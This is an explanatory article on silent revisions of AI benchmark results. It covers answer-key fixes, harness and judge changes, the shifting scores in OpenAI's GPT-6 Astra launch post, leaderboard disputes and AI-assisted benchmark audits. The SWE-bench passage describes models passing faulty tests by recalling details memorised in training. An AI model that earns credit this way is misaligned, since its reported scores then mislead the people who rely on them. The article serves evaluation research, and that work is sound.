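# Silent revision of results in automated evaluation and research pipelines

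## What can change in a result after it has been recorded?

Companies, universities and government institutes measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Software now does most of this work, putting each question to the model, storing the reply, grading it, averaging the grades and filling in a table. Some research groups also let AI models run experiments and draft the write-up. A pipeline is the whole chain of software and models that runs a test or study, grades it and reports the result. Whoever holds the files can change the result later at almost any point in the chain, even though it looks like a measurement taken on a single day.

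Many changes to recorded results are improvements, but silent revisions cause problems. A silent revision replaces a recorded result without keeping the old value or stating what changed, when, by whom and why. In most documented cases, people made the change with automated tools. Fewer documented cases involve an AI system altering a result by itself.

### Along the pipeline

A benchmark's owner can reword, replace or drop its items, which are the individual questions or tasks. On 14 April 2026, the ARC Prize foundation switched fifteen of the games in ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of small interactive games, to new versions. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists the old and new identifiers of each game, so readers can tell that a March run and a May run on those games were different tests.

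Most benchmark items come with a reference answer, which counts as correct, and together these answers form the answer key. Keys contain mistakes, and when a benchmark's owner corrects one, a recorded failure can become a pass even though the model's reply has not changed. Coding benchmarks often use a suite of tests instead of a key, and changing a test can have the same effect.

The harness is the software that gives items to a model and collects its responses and actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists decisions made in the harness, including how to build the model's context, how to parse its output, when to retry and when to stop. All of these affect the published score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep,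 and 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning state between requests. ARC Prize reports the two conditions separately and labels them. Without the labels, a change of harness would look like a large improvement in the model's ability.

The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. The research organisation Epoch AI ran open models through different hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the scores varied with the host. Some hosts cut replies short. In one case the setting for reasoning effort was not passed on to the model, which performed the same at all three levels. Readers can seldom check for such problems. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* found that in EveryEvalEver, a shared database of benchmark results, model providers had reported the platform serving the model 2% of the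 time and the temperature (the setting for randomness) less than 25% of the time.

The transcript is the stored record of what the model received, wrote and did. It is the one part that nobody should alter, because every later check depends on it. It can still be missing. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) started saving raw outputs partway through the study, so they are available for only 20 of 22 prompts. Benchmarks for agents (models that act over many steps) typically publish only pass or fail results. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because shortcuts and faults in the benchmark can raise or lower scores.

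A grader, which may be a program, a person or an AI model, then turns the transcript into a score. A language model used as a grader is called a judge. A benchmark's owners can replace its judge. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the new judge for a benchmark of long conversations because it agreed better with human ratings. The same update revised about 54 tasks, so either change could explain why a model moved on the new leaderboard.

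Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts when it is run again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the same judge on a pinned version moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI-made slide decks for banks, found that a new judge, or just a new session, can shift the score of an unchanged deck.

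Aggregation combines the item grades into one number. An evaluator who tries several wordings of a prompt can report either the mean or the maximum score across them. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compared 672 pairs of setups that differed only in this choice. The maximum is higher than the mean even for a model that is guessing, because scores vary from one wording to the next. ARC Prize's April update also changed the aggregation. It changed the human baseline on each level from the second-best person to the median person, and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15 times that baseline.

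Sarkar describes a case in which two sensible rules for choosing between repeated measurements gave different results. Sarkar asked eight models to describe the structure of the same prompts several times, and counted the pairs of prompt and model for which the repeated descriptions named exactly the same parts. Some pairs had been measured in more than one round, so Sarkar had to choose which round to use. Preferring the round with the larger budget gave 35 matches in 127 (27.6%), while preferring the earliest round gave 26 (20.5%). The choice of rule moved the headline figure by 7.1 points and changed the rank of three models, although the models' outputs were the same. Sarkar calls neither rule wrong, but criticises the failure to record which one was in use and to compare the results under both. The task is specialised and the samples are small, so this case doesn't show how large the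 effect usually is.

The report comes last, and may be a paper, a leaderboard or a blog post. Someone can change a figure in the report without changing anything it is based on, or not update the figure when what it is based on changes. OpenAI changed several scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

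### Which revisions need the model again

These changes come down to five operations, which differ in what a person must still have in hand to carry them out.

| Operation | What happens | Are stored transcripts enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | A grader goes over the stored transcripts again | Yes, though a judge needs new calls to the judge |
| Relabelling | Someone changes the reference answers; rescoring follows | Yes, if the questions stay the same |
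| Re-aggregation | Someone combines the same item scores by another rule | Yes; the item scores alone will do |
| Rerun | The tested model answers again and produces new transcripts | No; the model must still be available |
| Rewriting the report | Someone changes the published figure or text | It needs none, but a reader needs them to check the new text |

Rescoring takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the tested model. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a separate command for it, which applies the original grader or a different one to a finished log. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, the command adds the new scores to the log and keeps the old ones by default. An overwrite option removes the old scores. If the grader is a judge model, that model must be reachable. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command uses the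 model endpoint and settings recorded in the log.

Some changes to the harness require a rerun and others do not. If a parser missed correct answers because of odd formatting, a repaired parser can rescore the old transcripts. Giving the model a new tool requires a rerun, because the old transcripts can't show what the model would have done with it. Likewise, an owner can drop an item without a rerun, but a reworded question needs a new answer.

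Rerunning a study can also become impossible when its models are withdrawn. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone, so nobody can rerun it as specified. But Sarkar kept 293 raw outputs, and anyone can still use them to recompute several of the analyses. Sarkar estimates that with only summary tables, nobody could check half the paper.

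### Silent revision and open correction

The closest precedent comes from scientific journals. In *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) use "stealth correction" for a change that a publisher makes to a published article without a correction note or any other sign of it. They have listed 163 affected articles, 131 in a first survey and 32 in an update. The true number must be higher, because people notice such a change only when they happen to compare two versions.

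The new cases include Elsevier articles in which an image changed without notice. All of these articles were eventually retracted, but only four to twelve months after someone spotted the change, and readers had no warning in the meantime. The definition of a stealth correction is disputed. The publisher MDPI moved sixteen articles out of special issues whose editor was also an author of the article, and it denies that removing an article from a special issue's web page is a stealth correction.

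Aquarius and colleagues describe two harms from silent changes to articles, and both also apply to benchmark scores. People who read or cited the first version are unlikely to learn that it has changed. And once readers know that silent changes happen, they can no longer be sure of any article, even an unchanged one. Both harms occur whatever the motive for the change, and even if the new version is better. If a company silently corrects a wrong score, earlier readers are still left with the wrong one.

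Wrong results should still be corrected. A benchmark owner who finds a wrong reference answer and leaves it in place keeps publishing scores they know are wrong. In Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), the methodologist Tom Heyman of Leiden University called the publishers' interest in correcting the record commendable but objected to how they did it. Sarkar handled a correction better. An earlier version of the study called two families of models structurally inaccessible. In the later version, Sarkar withdraws that claim and says the most likely cause, though unproved, was a 60-second limit in Sarkar's own software that logged slow replies as failed connections.

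Some revisions are disclosed more fully than others. ARC Prize's April entry gives the date, the old and new scoring rules and the identifiers of the changed games, but no reason for the changes. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he would like an industry norm under which companies report what has changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. The EveryEvalEver database goes further in one respect. IBM Research says that nobody can delete or discreetly overwrite a record there, and that when two results conflict, both stay visible.

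### Three senses of reproducibility

Readers often ask whether a revised score is "reproducible", but the word has several meanings. *What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) describes the terminology as unsettled across the sciences. For benchmark results, it helps to separate three questions.

Recomputing the same score from the same transcripts is close to what the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines as reproducibility, which is getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, with near-exact agreement in many cases. A program that compares letters with an answer key should meet that standard. A judge may not, given the 21.2% of outcomes that flipped on a second pass. An exact recomputation therefore has to start from the judge's stored verdicts.

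Some variation in scores between runs is normal. Epoch AI got averages from 74% to 80% for one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and saw variation in the same range when it repeated a single setup. Researchers on the EveryEvalEver project reran tasks from the HELM leaderboard and mostly matched the official scores. IBM Research reports that they traced the mismatches to defects in procedure.

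The National Academies define replicability as agreement between studies that address the same question with their own data, and they treat success as a matter of degree. Scientifically Sound's *What does research reproducibility mean?* (2017) points out that scientists may agree on the findings and still draw different conclusions from them, so a conclusion can change even when the scores hold. Sarkar resampled the prompts 10,000 times to test how stable the ranking was. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. A new study would probably rank the same model last but might well rank a different one first.

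A score can pass the first two tests and still be wrong. If the answer key has errors, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong score.

### From 75% to 80% without a new answer

Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 items right, or 75%. The benchmark's owner later corrects the answer key, which turns eight failures into passes and two passes into failures. The model now has 150 + 8 − 2 = 156 items right, or 78%. The owner then decides that five other items, all of which the model failed, have no clear answer, and removes them. That leaves 156 right out of 195, or 80%. The score has risen by five percentage points, although nobody ran the model again.

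The corrected key changed ten grades, but the score shows only the net gain of six. Removing five items that the model had failed changed no grades but still raised the score by two percentage points, because those items no longer counted in the denominator. If the owner had instead removed five items that the model had passed, the score would have fallen to 151 of 195, or 77.4%.

Both steps may be justified, but that depends largely on how the owner searched for errors. A reviewer who checks only the items a model failed can find only corrections that raise its score. A reader cannot tell from the two percentages how the search was done, or even that a revision took place. Epoch AI's runs on a test of almost the same length differed by as much, so a reader could easily mistake the 80% for the result of a second run.

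The tools for leaving a trail exist. Inspect's command for excluding items, which UK AISI's *inspect log* documents, recomputes the score, keeps the earlier grades, records an author and a reason and leaves the transcript alone; its function for editing single scores (UK AISI's *Log Files*) also keeps the old value. National Academies pass on the advice to give every version of data and code its own identifier, which for a benchmark would include the answer key. To get back from 80% to 75%, a reader needs six facts:

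- the old value, 150 of 200, with the intermediate 156 of 200
- the new value, 156 of 195
- the cause of each step, here a corrected key and then the removal of unclear items
- the author of each step, and whether that was a person or an AI system
- the date of each step
- the fifteen affected items, with the old and new reference answers for ten of them and the grounds for removing the other five

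## What happened when published model scores changed without notice?

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Scores in the post changed within hours, and some changed again by the next day. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, worked out the sequence of changes from an internet archive, a service that saves dated copies of web pages.

### Two days of edits

OpenAI had planned to publish the post at 2 p.m. Eastern time. It put the post up shortly afterwards, took it down and then restored it, but most people couldn't open it until about 4 p.m. The company first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

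The archive's first five copies, saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m., all show the same hallucination rate for Astra. In the sixth, saved at 5:20 p.m., that rate and four other metrics were different. The table shows three of these five metrics. Its last column comes from a copy of the post itself, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, saved on 5 September.

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the latest from its rival Anthropic. The hallucination rate comes from an internal OpenAI test, and lower is better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ExploitBench row gives results on OpenAI's own version of a security benchmark, in which a model tries to turn 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

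| Score | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, as Fortune reported | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol, ExploitBench (OpenAI's version) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, reversion under investigation | 5.5%, with a footnote |

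Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 temporarily doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 because Fable 5.1's score fell. The published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable 5.1 probably went from 36 problems solved to 32. The ExploitBench change is also small in absolute terms. On 20 flaws, 5.5% and 11.5% equal 1.1 and 2.3 successful attacks, presumably averaged over repeated attempts.

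TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the changes mostly favoured Astra. That is a fair reading of the evening of 3 September, though there were exceptions even then. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Sol's ExploitBench score also rose, which made Astra's advance over it look smaller.

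By 5 September, most of the changes that made Astra look better were gone. Of the changes Forlini identified, those still in place were the two higher scores for Anthropic's models and a rise for Astra from 57.7% to 57.9% on a coding benchmark, so the lasting changes helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. But a customer or journalist who copied the table on launch evening would have recorded a hallucination rate half the one OpenAI now publishes.

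### OpenAI's explanation

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had "made fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models can do. Separate research teams calculate the metrics and pass them to a central team for publication. On this account, people made the changes using the output of automated tests, and nothing in the reporting suggests that an AI system edited the table by itself.

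Ordinary variation could easily explain a change of 0.2 points on a coding benchmark, but it is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points. According to the post, each score is also the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result across the settings for how long a model reasons, so an extra run cannot lower a score. When Sol's FrontierMath score dropped from 83% to 80.5%, somebody must have discarded a run, regraded it or applied a different rule.

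The hallucination rates for Astra and Sol fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values, which raises a similar doubt. Two models drifting independently would be unlikely to do that. It seems more plausible that both rates fell for a shared reason, such as a different grader, set of items or test setting, and that the old figures were then deliberately restored. OpenAI has not said what the cause was.

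The ExploitBench change is the only one that came with a specific explanation, and OpenAI has given two. It told Fortune that the 11.5% score reflected a level of reasoning that customers could not buy, and that it was therefore looking into going back to 5.5%. In a footnote to the 5 September copy, OpenAI instead calls the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using the maximum setting would not face, and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The 5.5% score is the better guide to the product under the first explanation and the worse one under the second, though both explanations may be accurate about different settings. The footnote includes both scores and a cause, but omits that the table had shown 11.5% on launch day.

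OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini. For HealthBench, it tested the Claude models itself, according to another footnote, using its own GPT-5.4 as the judge and replacing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 when Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5.1 refuse. A new run, a second pass by the judge or a different rule for refusals could each have moved the scores by one or two points. The footnote describes how OpenAI obtained the final scores, but not the earlier ones.

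### Suspicion and routine

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. Both have studied flaws in benchmarks, as Myers notes in *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. OpenAI therefore had an opportunity and a motive, but that isn't evidence that anyone did it. The reversals fit the theory poorly, since a company seeking higher scores has little reason to restore lower ones, though OpenAI may have restored them because a reporter was asking.

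Reuel and Hardy's other complaint, which is easier to check, is that Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing, had "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucinations, not even the number of items. In the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination section begins on page 19 and the next section on page 20.

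The number of items decides whether noise is a credible explanation at all. Suppose the test had 500 items and OpenAI ran it twice. Rates of 4.2% and 2% would then mean 21 errors and 10. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move it, would be

√(0.042 × 0.958 / 500 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 2.2 points would be two standard errors, which chance produces about one time in twenty. With 5,000 items the standard error would shrink to 0.35 points, and chance would be a very poor explanation. Without the item count, nobody outside OpenAI can do this sum.

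Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who wants companies to explain revised scores, was not surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, computing budget, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. His account makes an innocent explanation likely for at least some of the edits. It also means that OpenAI's teams probably had enough information to write a note on what had changed.

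OpenAI's online system card for the same model has a dated change log, and two entries from 9 September describe revisions to the text on alignment. The 5 September copy of the launch post has seventeen footnotes about test conditions and sources, but no notice that any score had changed.

### What an archived page can prove

Two archived copies with different numbers prove that somebody changed the hallucination rate on the page between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. This is good evidence because OpenAI doesn't control the archive and didn't dispute the changes. But most readers gained access around 4 p.m., during that period, so the copies can't show whether those readers ever saw the original rate on the live page.

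Copies of a web page don't show a change that was made and reversed between one copy and the next. They also don't show which run, setting or grader produced a number, or what the person who edited it intended. Only OpenAI's own records contain those facts.

Even the sequence of values can be uncertain. On 4 September, Fortune reported that Fable 5.1 scored 83% on FrontierMath, but the copy from the next day shows 87.8%. Either OpenAI changed the figure a third time or Fortune made a mistake, perhaps by reading the neighbouring column, where Sol's score is 83.0%. TNW also reports 83%, but it took the figure from Fortune, so it isn't independent support.

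The Japanese and English editions of OpenAI's post give different FrontierMath Tier 4 scores for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model. A copy of the Japanese edition from 10 September has 90.2%, while a copy of the English edition from 5 September has 87.8%. The figure may have changed between the two dates, or the two editions may have shown different figures at the same time. Copies of both editions from the same day would settle which happened.

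Changes are easier to trace in a public repository than on a web page. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model on GitHub, a site for sharing files and code, on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors within a day. Unless the owner rewrites the history, GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a file with the date and author of each change, so readers don't have to rely on an archive having saved the page in time.

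### Missing scores on a public leaderboard

Arena, which earlier went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The operator then fits a statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, to all the votes. On the usual scale, a model with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

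Only differences between ratings matter, and the operator estimates all the ratings together. Removing one model, or some of its votes, can therefore change the other models' ratings.

In April 2025, a dispute arose over which model a leaderboard score belonged to. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned to please human voters and differed from the public release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made this clearer. The operator released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and changed its policy. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

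*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, made a broader charge. It found that a handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model and retract scores they didn't like, and that one had tried 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place. As with the best of several prompt wordings, the best of 27 ratings will tend to be a lucky one. The paper also criticised the removal of models. As The Decoder summarised it, 205 of 243 models had disappeared from comparisons without explanation, while the operator officially listed only 47 as deprecated. (The two counts add up to more than 243, so they must overlap or come from different lists.)

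LMArena accepted some of this criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It promised to mark retired models explicitly and to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after a model's release. But it denied that private testing had much effect on the ratings. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. By the formula above, an 11-point lead gives a 51.6% chance of winning. LMArena said the paper's figure of more than 100 points, which would mean a 64% chance, came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It also pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. The private variants' scores were therefore never on the leaderboard. Leaving them out was selective publication,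 which is a different fault from replacing a published score.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows what came of one promise. Since 18 September 2025 a model tested anonymously before its release has carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes come in. The log also records changes to existing scores, in varying detail:

- On 13 January 2026 Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently. It reported minimal changes in rank, with larger swings possible for models with few votes.
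- On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The entry gives no reason.
- On 12 October 2026 it replaced the simple rules that detected failed commands in its ranking of AI agents with a judge model, and changed the scoring formula as well. The entry explains both steps at length and says that many models have shifted.

None of these entries lists the old scores beside the new ones. For October, Arena promised to publish scores for earlier data under the new method. Those scores will help readers compare models, but readers who want to know what the leaderboard showed in September need an earlier copy of the leaderboard or of its data.

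Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. Ganhotra says the trail should include audit results, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. Those records help a reader judge whether a score is sound, but the reader also needs the old score to trace a revision.

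## What happens when AI models help correct a benchmark's answers?

People write the reference answers, and on the hardest benchmarks few people can check them. By 2026 the best AI models could solve enough of these items to help find errors in the answer key. If a strong model's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong. In nearly all the cases below, people identified suspect items from a model's flags or failures, then decided what to change. The corrections often changed scores by more than the gaps between competing models.

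### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. At the launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated in *FrontierMath* that about one problem in 20 had an error, based on second reviews of a random subsample.

On 11 May 2026, in a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the number of corrections and removals:

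| Part | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch therefore changed or dropped 147 of the 350 problems (42%). *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter from the same day, described the errors as "small but critical" and reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

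Errors in the old answer key had lowered scores. Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) needed no change. If every error had prevented a correct solution from matching the reference answer, a perfect solver would have scored 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the record on version 1 as 50%, which may have been close to the highest score possible.

The effect of the correction alone on any one model's score is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and credits most of the rise to the corrected problems, but the two figures come from different reports. On the 48 private problems of the old Tier 4, 35.4% means 17 solved. Even if GPT-5.5 had been right on all 12 corrected problems and had failed all 7 removed ones, rescoring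 would have given it only 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score is slightly higher, so a new run or a different setting probably contributed.

Part of the jump from one error in 20 to 42% may come from different definitions of an error. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second review described in FrontierMath's technical report covered 35 problems and found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Counting only the wrong answers gives a rate close to one in 20. Counting the missing assumptions as well gives 23%, if the eight faults were in different problems. With only 35 problems reviewed, the true overall rate could have been anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The AI-assisted review probably also caught mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

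Epoch warned readers of the correction a month ahead, dated the change, counted the affected problems and kept version 1 available. But it has not said in the notice, changelog or newsletter which models did the review, how many flags people rejected, or whether anyone checked problems that no model had flagged. The final count of 147 problems is about 30 more than the third of the benchmark flagged in May, so the search continued after the notice. Outsiders can't check the corrections because all but twelve of the problems are private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to many of them.

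### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of them, certifying 668 without changes, repairing 1,143 and labelling the other 689 uncertain.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence. Two expert teams then independently proposed corrections to items that looked faulty but repairable. Models generated further proposals, and internal experts settled on a final version with as few edits as possible. An item stayed uncertain if resolving it would have required unusual assumptions, outside authorities or expertise the team lacked, or if the experts could not agree.

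Zhai and colleagues describe the models as advisers. They did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer key was right, though repeated failure by strong models could prompt a second look. The prompts in their appendix make the models' role slightly less clear. One includes the line "You are the final adjudicator" and asks the model to choose among repair candidates, a decision the main text assigns to experts.

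Seven models' scores on the text-only questions rose by 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. No model overtook another. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose question or answer had changed.

GPT-5.2's 52.5% on the repaired questions is higher than its score on the whole corrected benchmark, and the other six models also scored higher on the repaired questions. These questions were therefore easier for models than the average question. Wrong answer keys may have made easy questions look hard, or some repairs may have moved the key towards answers that models tend to give. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the experts' independent repairs make the first more likely.

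Most of the team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on this benchmark. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it. For six of the seven models, the gain in the paper's text differs from the one in its results table. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 gains 10.79 points in one and 11.50 in the other. Someone may have updated only one set of figures.

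### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI chose to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a faulty benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model's fix passes if it satisfies a suite of software tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes over details, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests required features that the description had left out.

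Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably.

Repairing the tests would have solved only part of the problem. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When a model passes a faulty test because it remembers such details, an audit of failed tasks will not reveal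 the fault.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outside audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

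### What a review of disagreements misses

Checking only the items on which a model and the answer key disagree saves a great deal of work, but it misses any error in the key that the model repeats. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 10 of them with wrong keys. The reviewing model answers 70 of the other 90 correctly. On the 10 with wrong keys, it answers 6 correctly, repeats the key's error on 2 and makes a different error on 2. Its published score is 70 + 2 = 72, since the benchmark counts the two repeated errors as correct.

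People now review the 28 items on which the model's answer differs from the key: 20 sound items that the model got wrong, 6 bad ones that it got right, and 2 bad ones on which the model's answer and the key are wrong in different ways. If the reviewers are always right, they correct eight keys. Six of the corrections turn a failure into a pass, so the model's score rises to 78. Nobody reviews the two items on which the model's answer matches a wrong key, so the model still gets credit for them. If the reviewers checked all 100 items, they would correct those two keys as well, and the score would be 76.

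The bias matters more in a comparison between two models. Suppose a second model also gets 70 of the sound items and 6 of the bad ones right, but its 6 include both items on which the reviewing model repeated the key's error. Suppose also that the second model never repeats an error in the key.

| | Before review | Disagreements reviewed | Every item reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model's score | 72 | 78 | 76 |
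| Second model's score | 70 | 74 | 76 |
| Wrong keys left | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Items people must read | 0 | 28 | 100 |

The two models are equally good, but the faulty key gave the reviewing model a two-point lead. The partial review removed eight of the key's ten errors, and every correction was right, yet the lead grew to four points. The review improved the key but made the comparison between these two models less accurate.

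Zhang (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents. Zhang found the errors by looking at questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. In one, the answer key gave the change in an Amazon account as 60.3% when the amount had fallen by 60.3%. Zhang changed 106 of 1,082 entries and published the old and new versions of each, with reasons for all but 13. But Zhang calls the corrections a "biased slice" and says the error rate of the whole benchmark is still unknown because nobody has audited a random sample.

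Reviewing only the questions that a model fails can miss many of a benchmark's faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts read all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and the experts found faults in 30. Under the old answer key, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. A review of the 14 questions it always failed would have found at most 14 of the 30 faulty questions. Some of the other faults may never have affected a score, because a model can guess an assumption that the question's author forgot to state.

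On four other physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues restricted the review to the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The reviewers blamed the question or its reference answer in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12. This is strong evidence that the old scores were too low, but weaker evidence about how the models compare, because nobody reviewed the 252 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed.

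In the physics part of HLE, reviewers removed 86 of the 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Of the 116 questions left, 104 were ones it had passed, which nobody had checked. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3%, and Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0%. Afterwards they scored 78.7%, 75.7% and 72.8%, respectively. The highest score went to the model whose failures determined which questions were reviewed. This is what we would expect from the selection effect, but the model may also just be better at physics. Ansari and colleagues point out that it had often solved the removed questions correctly despite a wrong reference answer, so the removals didn't just hide its failures.

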